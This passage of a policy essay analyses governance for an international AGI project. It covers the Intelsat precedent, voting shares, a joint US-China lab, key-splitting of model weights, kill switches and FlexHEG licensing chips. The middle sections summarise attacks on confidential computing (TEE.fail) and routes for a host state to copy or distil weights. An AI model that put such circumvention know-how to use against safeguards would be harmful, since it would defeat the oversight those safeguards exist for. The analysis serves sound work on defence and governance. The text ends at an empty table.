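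Rein and Frank argue that the United States still had a treaty obligation not to undermine Intelsat, and that a change of economic policy was probably no excuse. Intelsat's assembly could expel a member that broke the agreement, but if it had expelled the United States, Intelsat would have lost its largest user. The assembly had never turned down a separate system. Schwartz lists European, Arab and Indonesian-led networks among those it had approved, along with Algeria's use of Soviet satellites. Only an American court overruled the American government. In 1988 a federal appeals court set aside a licence for a satellite link to Jamaica because the FCC had granted it only on the ground that it was cheaper than Intelsat. Domestic law can thus restrain a leading state where a treaty does not, but that state's legislature can change the law, and Congress had already endorsed limited competition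 in 1985.

Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. By then it faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, which forced it to cut prices in rich countries. Its rules required equal prices for all, so it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill.

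Competition with the Soviet Union and the need for ground stations abroad seem to have kept the United States in the arrangement for its first twenty years. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so any international system requires the consent of foreign governments. The United States never stopped needing that consent, which may be why it loosened its commitment gradually and kept consulting. A state with the best AI would not need it, because it could run its models at home, though it might still want foreign customers.

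### "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposed adapting the early Intelsat to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The author describes the proposal as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. Half its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would agree not to train models with more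 than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its approval and oversight. Non-member countries that respected this limit would receive some benefits. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with non-members that broke it.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them, or a little under 2 per cent each if they divided it evenly. Later members, including companies, could buy another 23 per cent in stages, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

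Suppose first that countries hold all the equity and that all of it carries votes. The United States can then pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). In the draft treaty, major decisions include choosing the developer, deploying a model, amending the treaty and enforcing it. To pass one, the United States needs the votes of another 14.7 percentage points of equity and the agreement of five other founders.

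Any four founders can block a major decision, even if they hold only 7.5 points among them. Countries outside the founding group could not block one even together, because they would hold at most 33 points, just short of the third needed. China could join as a later member, but even if it bought the whole 23 per cent, it could not block anything on its own. Nothing could pass without the United States, because all the others together have 48 points.

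The American position could be stronger still. Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent, and Forethought leaves open whether reserved or unsold equity counts when the members vote. If only the equity in the hands of voting countries counts, the result depends on who has joined:

| Countries that vote | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 77.6% | none |
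| Founders and countries with reserved equity | 67.5% | none |
| Founders and later members | 57.8% | 8.0 points |
| All of these | 52.0% | 14.7 points |

In the first years, before other countries had bought in, the United States might therefore have two-thirds of the votes without any allies. The only remaining check would be the separate count of founders. Forethought includes that count in its summary of the plan, but the draft treaty at the end of the same document requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could be able to amend the treaty alone from the start. This looks like an oversight that one sentence would fix, but most of the allies' influence depends on the founder count.

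Even with the count of founders restored, enforcement would depend on the United States. If it broke the rules, the other members would need two-thirds of the votes to act against it, and they could never have more than 48 per cent. Baruch had tried to keep this kind of veto out of his 1946 atomic plan. The United States could apparently also change the limit on outside training runs by itself, since the project may change that limit and doing so is not listed as a major decision.

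The timing of the renegotiation is a further difficulty. As with Intelsat, the first agreement would be temporary, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) defend a temporary agreement because the first AGI project could turn into a world government in all but name. They argue that nobody yet knows how to design a world government well, and that AGI could help with the design. But in 1969 the Europeans were bargaining with the United States as its lead shrank, whereas the allies in an AGI project might have to negotiate their permanent rights when they had least to offer.

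### What the host would still need

Before the project succeeds, the allies can offer a large share of its funding. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the members raised that sum in proportion to the equity they bought, the other founders would supply about $167 billion and the later members about $256 billion. That much money would give the United States a strong reason to sign. Once the project has spent it, though, the allies can only withhold the next payment, and a project whose AI can do most paid work is unlikely to be short of funds.

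Foreign researchers also give their governments influence at the start, because some of the best researchers are not American and might be reluctant to help the United States build AGI alone. But AGI as Forethought defines it can do the researchers' work too, so the more the project succeeded, the less it would need them.

Chips are probably the allies' strongest source of leverage. In its 2025 history, Forethought notes that the United States depends on allies for AI much more than it did for satellites. There is currently no substitute for the chipmaking equipment from ASML in the Netherlands or the chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Forethought adds that this could change if the United States built up its own industry, or once it had enough chips to develop AGI. A supplier can withhold new chips but cannot recall those already in American data centres. As with Britain's uranium, the leverage lasts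 only until the other side has enough stock or a new source. The proposal also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, so Taiwan's government would not be among the nine whose agreement counts separately.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a private company is unlikely to keep AGI out of its government's hands, because the government has far more force, can monitor the company, and can step in once the company becomes too powerful. The same reasoning suggests that the United States could nationalise a joint project that relies on an American contractor and keeps half its computers on American soil.

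A rough calculation shows how much keeping the other half of the computing power abroad would deter the United States from seizing the project. Suppose the project earns 100 a year, in proportion to its computing power. The United States receives 52 if it keeps the agreement. If it seizes everything on its territory, including a usable copy of the model, and loses the rest, it earns 50. Placing data centres abroad therefore provides some of the deterrence that Barnard and colleagues expected from dispersed atomic plants. But with only 4 per cent more computing power at home, the United States would earn as much alone as under the agreement, and it could deploy models without asking anybody. Forethought would add shared kill switches and divide the model weights among the founders, to make a seizure less useful.

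One reply is that the American terms are generous on purpose. A state that already has most of the votes and half the income has less to gain by breaking the agreement than one with a small share. Forethought also doubts that Washington would accept anything weaker, and compares its plan with realistic alternatives, above all an American project in which the allies have no say. This is a good argument for an ally deciding whether to join, but a less convincing explanation of why the United States would stay. Forethought thinks one threat that could persuade Washington to negotiate is a rival programme, modelled on the European aircraft maker Airbus. Allies that joined would have to give up that option because of the ban on outside training.

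MacAskill and Hadshar offer another defence, based on the number of governments involved. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democratic country would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders would all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, assuming the four risks are independent. A reader commenting as Ebenezer Dukakis questioned a similar assumption, suggesting that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots, so the same faction could gain power in several countries. The calculation also assumes that each government can stop the others. If the host can take over the project by force, the risk returns to roughly 20 per cent, the chance that the host's own leader would try.

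Both the need for a joint project and the ease of sustaining it depend on how abruptly AI improves. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the 2026 proposal, says in a footnote that its author has become more hesitant about such a project. One reason is that the author now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will produce only modest acceleration. In that case the United States would still need foreign chips and an agreement would be easier to sustain, but it would also be less necessary. In 2025, Forethought left open whether any mechanism could enforce the members' commitments in the harder case where one member gains a decisive strategic advantage.

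### A laboratory shared with the rival

Forethought's plan would give China three choices: join as a minor investor, stay out and stop training the most advanced models, or lose AI-related trade. Forethought admits that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose making China an equal partner instead.

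Their argument begins with the danger of preventive war. Mutual disarmament would reduce the danger, but both countries would lose the medical, scientific and economic benefits of advanced AI. Sharing looks more promising, because a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader could let its rival catch up at once. But a promise to share is hard to believe, because either government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

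Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two countries jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. It would merge a leading company from each side, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and offer the highest pay and the most computing power. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also have roughly equal shares of the computing power used to run AI models, since a model is of little use to a state that can run far fewer copies than its rival.

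This protects the lagging party better than shares would. If the United States seized the laboratory, China would still have its copy of the latest model, and could run it if its half of the computing power was in China. But that protection would weaken as the United States trained newer models on the computers it had seized. The protection also depends on where the models are trained, which Goldstein and Salib leave open. If all the training happened in one country, that country could wait for an especially capable model and then refuse to hand over the other side's copy, so it would be safer for both to have two equal sites, one in each country.

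The joint laboratory also does not fully remove the problem of secret models. Goldstein and Salib rely on it staying ahead of everyone else, which is plausible as long as progress depends mainly on the best people and the most chips, but less plausible if AI does much of the research. Each government would receive the best available model and could use it for research in a secret laboratory. If each officially runs 50 units of computing power and one secretly runs another 50, that government has twice as many AI researchers as its partner, all based on the same model. Goldstein and Salib do not describe any inspections that would find the hidden chips.

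They might answer that scientists from both countries would work together and share ideas, which they count as an advantage of the plan. Those scientists might notice if their best colleagues started leaving for a national project, which would give some warning. But a secret project staffed mostly by AI would need to recruit few scientists.

The joint laboratory would therefore protect the weaker side mainly by stopping a large gap from opening. If one opened anyway, China could withdraw its staff and money, but by then the United States might need neither. The plan also requires more of the United States at the outset than Forethought's does. The United States would have to give up any lead it has and accept an equal division of computing power, while it still restricts China's access to advanced chips. Goldstein and Salib think this is worthwhile because each country gives up only the chance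 to dominate the other. A government that expects to win the race may see that as a lot to give up.

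## Split model weights and shared kill switches

If a joint laboratory gives every government its own copy of the model, it has nothing left to withhold from one that breaks away. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would instead encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that decrypting them would take two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches on all the data centres, including the American half. Forethought includes both safeguards in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. But it proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible", and its draft treaty text mentions neither safeguard.

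### Dividing a key among nine founders

The weights of a very large model can fill a terabyte or more, so the project would probably encrypt the whole file with one short key and divide only the key among n holders. In this arrangement, called a k-of-n key, at least k holders must combine their shares to use the key. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which for k = 2 needs only a straight line.

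Suppose the key is 5, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 5 + 4x. The first country receives the height of the line at x = 1, which is 9. The second receives 13 and the third 17. If the first and third countries meet, they can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. Going back one step from 9 gives 5, the key. The first country alone knows only that the line passes through 9 at x = 1. A key of 5 with a slope of 4 fits that, but so does a key of 6 with a slope of 3, and every other key fits with some slope. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that leaves every possible key equally likely. To require three holders, the computer draws a parabola, which takes three points to fix. To require six, it uses a curve that takes six points to fix.

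With nine founders and a threshold of six, the United States needs five partners to decrypt the model. Any four founders can block decryption by refusing. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, and so could the four chip-supplying countries. Six allies could also decrypt the model without American consent, since 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States. Under the project's voting rules, however, nothing can pass without American votes, so the treaty would have to specify whether the allies may decrypt the model without the United States.

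The allies could use that power only if they also had the encrypted file and enough chips to run the model. Each founder should therefore keep a full encrypted copy, which is useless to a thief without the key.

A threshold of six is also safer than requiring all nine. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for licensing chips. They point out that if every holder must agree, every holder has a veto, and an attacker can block the system by destroying a single key. With a threshold of six, the remaining founders can still use the model after three parts are lost.

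### Copying the weights while the model runs

A divided key protects a model in storage, but to run the model, somebody has to reassemble the key and decrypt the weights inside a data centre. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of Nvidia's H100 chip, notes that data must be in readable form in the chip's memory before the chip can work on it. The weights are also readable throughout training, before there is a finished model to encrypt. Whoever controls the data centre may therefore be able to copy them without asking the other founders for anything.

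A one-terabyte model could be copied in under two minutes through a single encrypted link between a chip and its host computer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the speed of such a link at about 10 gigabytes per second. The founders have three possible remedies: chips that block their own operator from reading the weights, calculations that never bring the weights together, and foreign staff in the building.

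**Confidential computing** uses processors that can isolate a program from the people who run the machine. These processors encrypt data moving between chips and produce an attestation, a signed report of which software is running. The founders would release their parts of the key only to machines whose attestations they had checked. In principle, the United States could then own the building without seeing the weights.

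The protection causes a modest slowdown. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested eight Nvidia B200 chips with the protection on and off. With it on, running a model was 1 to 3 per cent slower with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard software, and training was 10 to 13 per cent slower. Their tests covered a single machine, whereas a frontier training run needs a great many. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

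The security is much more doubtful. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, defeated protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia using physical access to the machine and equipment costing under $1,000. They could produce valid attestations for programs running without protection. In the joint project, the founders would check such an attestation, find nothing wrong and release the key to an unprotected machine. Intel has indicated that it cannot repair current processors with an update. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

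These attacks matter less to ordinary customers, who can choose a cloud company they trust. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks, and rely on the operator to secure the building. Chuang and colleagues describe one defence, which is to check that a machine stands in a trusted facility. That does not help the founders, because the operator they need protection from is the host government. Gu and colleagues, in the threats they consider for Nvidia's H100, exclude attacks that open the chip package to probe its memory, since these are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. But a government with hundreds of thousands of chips could accept losing quite a few.

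Newer chips may close part of the gap. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that its successor encrypts it. But the processor still has to decrypt the numbers before it can multiply them.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so Washington could also obtain the weights by legal order, without an attack. Nvidia, for example, signs the low-level software that its chips will accept, and Washington could order it to sign a version that leaks the weights. The other founders would find this hard to detect, because most of the system is secret. Confidential computing therefore does badly on the second of the five tests, whether a device works without the leader's consent.

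**Computation on divided data.** The founders could also run the model without ever assembling its weights on one machine. In secure multi-party computation, each party computes on a random-looking piece of the data and exchanges intermediate results with the others, and together they obtain the model's answer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, rates cryptographic methods like this as the strongest protection it covers.

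The difficulty is that models run very slowly under full cryptographic protection. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and finds that the largest model run this way had 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). That record dates from 2024, and public models have passed a trillion parameters. One three-party system needs 164 seconds to produce each token, a word or part of a word, from a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper projects about 2.6 hours per token for a 405-billion-parameter model, so a 400-token answer would take about 43 days.

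Those times assume a fast local network. But the method is secure only if the parties do not secretly pool their pieces, and *Beyond Latency* (2026) notes that this is hard to guarantee when all the machines are in one place. Its long-distance test network has a delay of 70 milliseconds per exchange, compared with 0.02 milliseconds in a single building. Most of the systems in Das and colleagues' review also assume that every party follows the rules and only tries to see information it shouldn't, which is optimistic for a government planning to break a treaty. All these times are for running a finished model, so the problem of copying during training would remain.

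Divided computation is quickly getting faster. *Cerium* (2025) reports a roughly 86-fold speed-up over an earlier estimate for a related technique, which calculates directly on encrypted data. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model took 43 seconds on eight chips to begin its answer, compared with 0.02 seconds unencrypted on one. That system hides the user's question from the operator but leaves the weights readable, so it indicates only how slow such calculations are. Divided computation might become practical for occasional small tasks, but it is nowhere near fast enough for a project to run millions of copies of its best model.

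**Multinational staff.** The remaining remedy is for staff from several founders to run the building together. Harack and colleagues describe data centres where nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree. Inspectors check equipment when it arrives, and cameras and other sensors monitor for tampering without recording what the chips calculate. This might reveal someone attaching a device to a server, which the chips themselves would not detect.

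Staff can make secret copying harder and turn an open seizure into an unmistakable breach, but they cannot hold a building against an army. How much warning they give depends on whether they notice copying within the minutes it takes. Staff could also leak sensitive material. Harack and colleagues observe that nobody can wipe a person's memory like a computer's, and they discuss keeping staff who have seen such material away from AI companies for years. They do not estimate what any of this would cost.

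Protecting model weights from outsiders also increases dependence on the host. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. At the American sites, that help would come from the American government, so its security agencies would know the sites' defences in detail.

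### What custody does not cover

Even if the remedies work and the United States never gets a copy, it could still obtain much of the model's value in other ways, most obviously through American staff who know how the project trained it. If the original training run took three months on all the project's chips, repeating it on the American half would take six, or three if the methods had meanwhile become twice as efficient. It would take longer without the project's chips. Forethought wants training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so repeating one with the computing power of an ordinary American effort might take between nine months and two and a half years. All these figures assume that the original run took three months and that the training data is available.

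A government could also train a new model on the old one's answers, a technique called distillation. This requires many answers but no access to the weights. American agencies and companies would be among the project's biggest users and could collect the answers during normal work, long before any breach. The copy would probably be weaker than the original. A reasonable guess is that distillation would take weeks or a few months, but this is much less certain than the retraining estimate. The project could look for users who collect suspiciously large numbers of answers, but it would be hard to distinguish a government that uses the model for everything from one that is copying it.

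Finally, if the model has already designed a better chip, a new weapon or a cheaper way to train AI, its American users will still have that invention after the model is disabled. A cheaper training method would also help them rebuild the model sooner.

| Route around custody | What the United States would need | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights at an American site | A working way past the protections | Minutes |
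| Retrain from known methods | The data and half the project's chips | 3 to 6 months |
| Retrain without the project's chips | The data and an ordinary national effort | 9 to 30 months |
| Train a new model on the old one's answers | A large stock of answers | Weeks to months (a guess) |
| Use existing inventions | Nothing more | None |

The rough calculation for the joint project can be used to estimate the effect of such a delay. The project earned 100 a year. The United States received 52 a year if it kept the agreement and 50 if it seized its half along with a usable model, or 520 and 500 over ten years. If custody works and rebuilding the model takes six months, seizure yields only 475, so the loss from breaking the agreement rises from 20 to 45. But if the United States could earn 60 a year alone, perhaps because it builds data centres faster than its partners, it would get 570 even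 after the delay, more than the 520 from keeping the agreement. Custody imposes a one-time loss, so a leader that earns more each year by breaking away will eventually recover it.

### Who can press the switch

Kill switches are meant to stop a model that is already running, which refusing to decrypt it cannot do. Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use them alone or several would have to agree. Letting one founder act alone would make mistaken shutdowns likely. If each of the nine has a 1 per cent chance per year of triggering a shutdown in error, the chance that at least one does so is about 9 per cent per year and 60 per cent over ten years. Requiring two founders to agree would cut the annual chance to about 0.3 per cent, if their mistakes are independent. They may well not be, since five of the founders share intelligence and the same false report could mislead all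 five.

The damage from a mistake depends on what the switch does. Cutting the power is easy to reverse, even for a host that has seized the building. Destroying the chips is permanent, so a false alarm does lasting damage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) addresses the same trade-off in its design for an enclosure that permanently disables a chip when somebody tampers with it, and requires that false alarms be rare. A middle option is to wipe the memory. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory in a shared facility. After a mistaken wipe, six founders could decrypt the model again from their stored copies and lose perhaps a few days' work, but a wipe also leaves the chips intact for whoever holds the building.

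A switch that one country can use alone also invites blackmail. A founding country with under 2 per cent of the equity could threaten to stop the whole project unless it got a better deal. Requiring several countries to act together weakens that threat, but it also makes it easier for the United States to prevent the switch from being used. If any one of the eight allies can act, the United States has to deter all eight. If six must act together, it only has to deter three. A threshold of two looks like a sensible compromise, because no country could blackmail the project alone and the United States would still have to deter seven of the eight.

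Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the shared switches and offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. This limits blackmail and the damage from mistakes. But if ownership matched the founders' equity, the eight allies together could destroy only 22 per cent of the chips, and the United States would keep the rest.

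### When the host takes the building

Harack and colleagues assume that a host state can always take a site by force. Foreign staff could run the site like an embassy, but the host would still control which people and equipment reach it. The American consultants of 1946 thought the same about guarding atomic plants.

A kill switch therefore has to work before the host disables it, and the host chooses the moment. It can cut the cables first, so that no signal arrives from abroad, and then remove the staff. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission would get round this, because cutting the cable would itself shut them down. (It would also turn every long network fault into a false alarm.)

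Even if the switch worked, an allied leader would have to decide to use it. Destroying data centres on American soil would be a hostile act against a country that might by then be far stronger and that protects most of the other founders militarily. The Canadian prime minister, for example, might reasonably prefer a bad settlement to using it. The threat is more believable if shutdown is automatic, or if the switch only wipes memory.

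Suppose the allies do act and every switch in the United States works. The allies would have no reason to shut down the half of the project's chips on their own territory. If the project has 100 units of computing power, the United States loses 50. Its remaining computing power depends on how many chips American companies own outside the project, because the proposed treaty limits large training runs but not chip ownership. If they own another 50 units, the American total drops from 100 to 50, and work that took a month takes two. If they own 5, it drops from 55 to 5, and most large-scale work stops.

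In both cases the United States needs the same time to replace what it lost, which is one year if it can add 50 units a year. Older chips would help in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of AI chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. Disabling the American half would therefore probably delay the United States rather than stop it, unless its former partners could also cut off the supply of new chips.

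A year could still matter a great deal, because six allies could keep running the newest model on their own 50 units and try to catch up. They would be much less likely to succeed if the United States had copied the weights before it took the building, because it could then run the same model on its remaining chips to speed up the rebuilding.

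## Chips that enforce rules signed by several states

A host can disable a kill switch before anyone uses it. If every chip instead needed regular permission from several governments to keep running, a leader would depend on the others for the chips it already owned as well as for the next generation. Nobody has built such a chip, but engineers have some of the parts, and the US Congress may soon require a simple one.

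### Location checks and licences

Location checks are among the most practical of the proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to AI chips that report or restrict their use. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the signed reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but a chip can seem nearer only if somebody extracts its key and puts it in another machine.

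*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these checks as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. It cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A licence goes further, because the chip slows down or stops when the licence runs out. Ansari describes two designs. One, from RAND, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The other, by James Petrie, would scatter thousands of security blocks across the chip, each able to disable an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few, because each block also needs circuitry to protect it against electrical snooping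 and interference.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms in all, including these:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term |
| Chips that need a licence to keep running | Requires research and development |
| A sealed processor that proves how a chip was used | Requires research and development |
| Training runs that several governments must approve | Speculative |

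The mechanisms that would help a treaty most tend to be the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. A programme that began in early 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. If one state pulls ahead before then, many of its chips will have no controls.

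### What Congress may require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced American AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker who had to agree (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law, but on 4 December congressional leaders were still preparing the text for release.

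The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. An earlier draft offered three methods: inspections, company statements, or timed signals like those described above. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about this. At the end of November it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its chips.

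Some critics worry more about security than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that rely on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, and that adding a location check to this data would require little technical change. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never contain kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

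The act could still lead to stronger controls. Under the Senate version summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Secretary would have a year to study further measures, including protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is calculating. The Secretary could then require them within two years. This might put some components of a treaty chip into mass production. But the United States alone would set the rules, which would apply to its customers abroad without restraining the United States itself.

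### How a FlexHEG chip would work

A treaty needs a chip that no single government controls. The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor. Its design would be public, so that any government could look for hidden weaknesses. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip.

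The guarantee processor could report on how the chip is used by counting the calculations behind each result and passing the count along in a signed receipt. Adding up the receipts gives the total computation that went into a model, so the processor can certify that the total was below an agreed limit without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. It could also enforce the limit directly by blocking any step that would take a training run over it.

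*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how states could share control of such rules. For example, the United States, China and the European Union could be the "approvers", whose public keys the manufacturer builds into every chip. A chip would accept a new set of rules only if all three had signed it. No approver could therefore loosen the rules alone, even for its own chips on its own soil.

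Each set of rules also has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, which the chip tracks with its own clock. Otherwise, a state could keep the old rules on its chips while everyone else installed stricter ones. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules in time, a majority (here, any two) can extend the old ones. If that fails too, the chip locks down or falls back on a permanent set of baseline rules. These might allow small clusters of chips to run anything, and large ones to run only models that the approvers had already declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. They also warn that it would be technically very hard to get right, and nobody could force owners to install a correction later.

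Every approver can block a change, so the lagging parties cannot tighten the rules without the leader's consent. Suppose the rules cap the computing power of a training run, and training methods then triple in efficiency each year. Two years later, a run at the cap produces a model that would once have needed nine times as much computing power, but the leader can veto a lower cap. One of Aarne and Petrie's variants would avoid part of this problem by first banning all large computations. The approvers would then gradually add exceptions for kinds of work they considered safe, so the leader would need the others' consent for any new kind of large computation.

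Operating licences would give the approvers more direct control, because a licence can apply to a single chip, whereas rules are the same for every chip. Licences have to expire, because a chip's owner could block a stop signal but cannot forge a renewal. If any one approver's signature is enough, each government can keep its own chips running and none can shut down another's. If every approver must sign, any of them can shut down all the others' chips by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this mutual veto would give a lagging state the leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

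This partly answers Nvidia's objection. There would be no stop command for a hacker to send, and if all the governments must sign a licence, stealing one government's key would not be enough to issue one. An attacker could still try to block renewals, but a three-month licence would give the owner time to get the renewal file another way. The objection remains strong against a licence that only Washington can issue.

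Letting a licence lapse is a more believable threat than destroying a data centre, but it would still be drastic if hospitals and banks ran on the same chips. The threat would be more usable if a lapse stopped only the development of new models and left existing services running, because an approver could then carry it out while harming fewer bystanders.

### Holding the other approvers hostage

The veto that protects a lagging state can also help a leading state that is ready to leave the agreement. Suppose the United States secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips, then refuses to sign any more updates. When the current rules expire, Chinese and European chips lock down while American chips keep running. Aarne and Petrie regard this as especially dangerous, because the state that has broken the system can use the remaining controls against everyone else.

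The majority extension is meant to prevent this. With three approvers, China and the European Union could extend the current rules, and their chips would keep working. But if the United States and China are the only approvers, a majority requires both, so the extension gives no protection.

Letting a single approver extend the rules creates a different problem. After all the approvers sign a stricter update, one of them could quietly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Inspectors could require every chip to certify which version it is running, but a government could falsely report some chips as lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures, so that nobody could secretly approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further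 research.

Under majority control, two approvers out of three could threaten to let everyone's rules expire unless the third gave them what they wanted. If a majority could also write new rules, it could slow down the type of chip or model that one country mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, but they add that states might accept majority control if they were uncertain enough about which of them it would be used against. States are most uncertain about this before any of them has pulled ahead.

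### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a state would break such an agreement. Two rival states can each keep it, or break it and race for dominance in AI. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of the agreement to each state while both keep it. It equals 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement. If it is 1.5, winning is worth half as much again.
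- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a major war or AI that escapes human control.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first will win the race, provided that no catastrophe happens.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A state that breaks the agreement therefore gains something only if there is no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P(doom), and it then wins, which has probability P(W|D). Its expected payoff is U(W) multiplied by both probabilities. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so the state keeps it if

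U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. They base the second figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They expect the risk to be higher if states do not coordinate. With these values, 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the agreement holds if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. Two evenly matched states, each with P(W|D) near 0.5, would both keep the agreement.

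A leader has a stronger incentive to break the agreement. If its chance of winning is 0.95, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35 × 0.95 = 1.28, compared with 1 for keeping it. The leader would keep the agreement only if 1.5 × 0.95 × (1 − P(doom)) were less than 1, which requires a P(doom) above about 0.30, three times the risk Aarne and Petrie assume. Even a leader certain to win would keep the agreement if it put the risk above one third, because 1.5 × (1 − P(doom)) would then be less than 1.

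The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning:

| U(W) | Highest P(W\|D) at which the agreement holds, if P(doom) is 0.1 | Lowest P(doom) that deters a leader with a 0.95 chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
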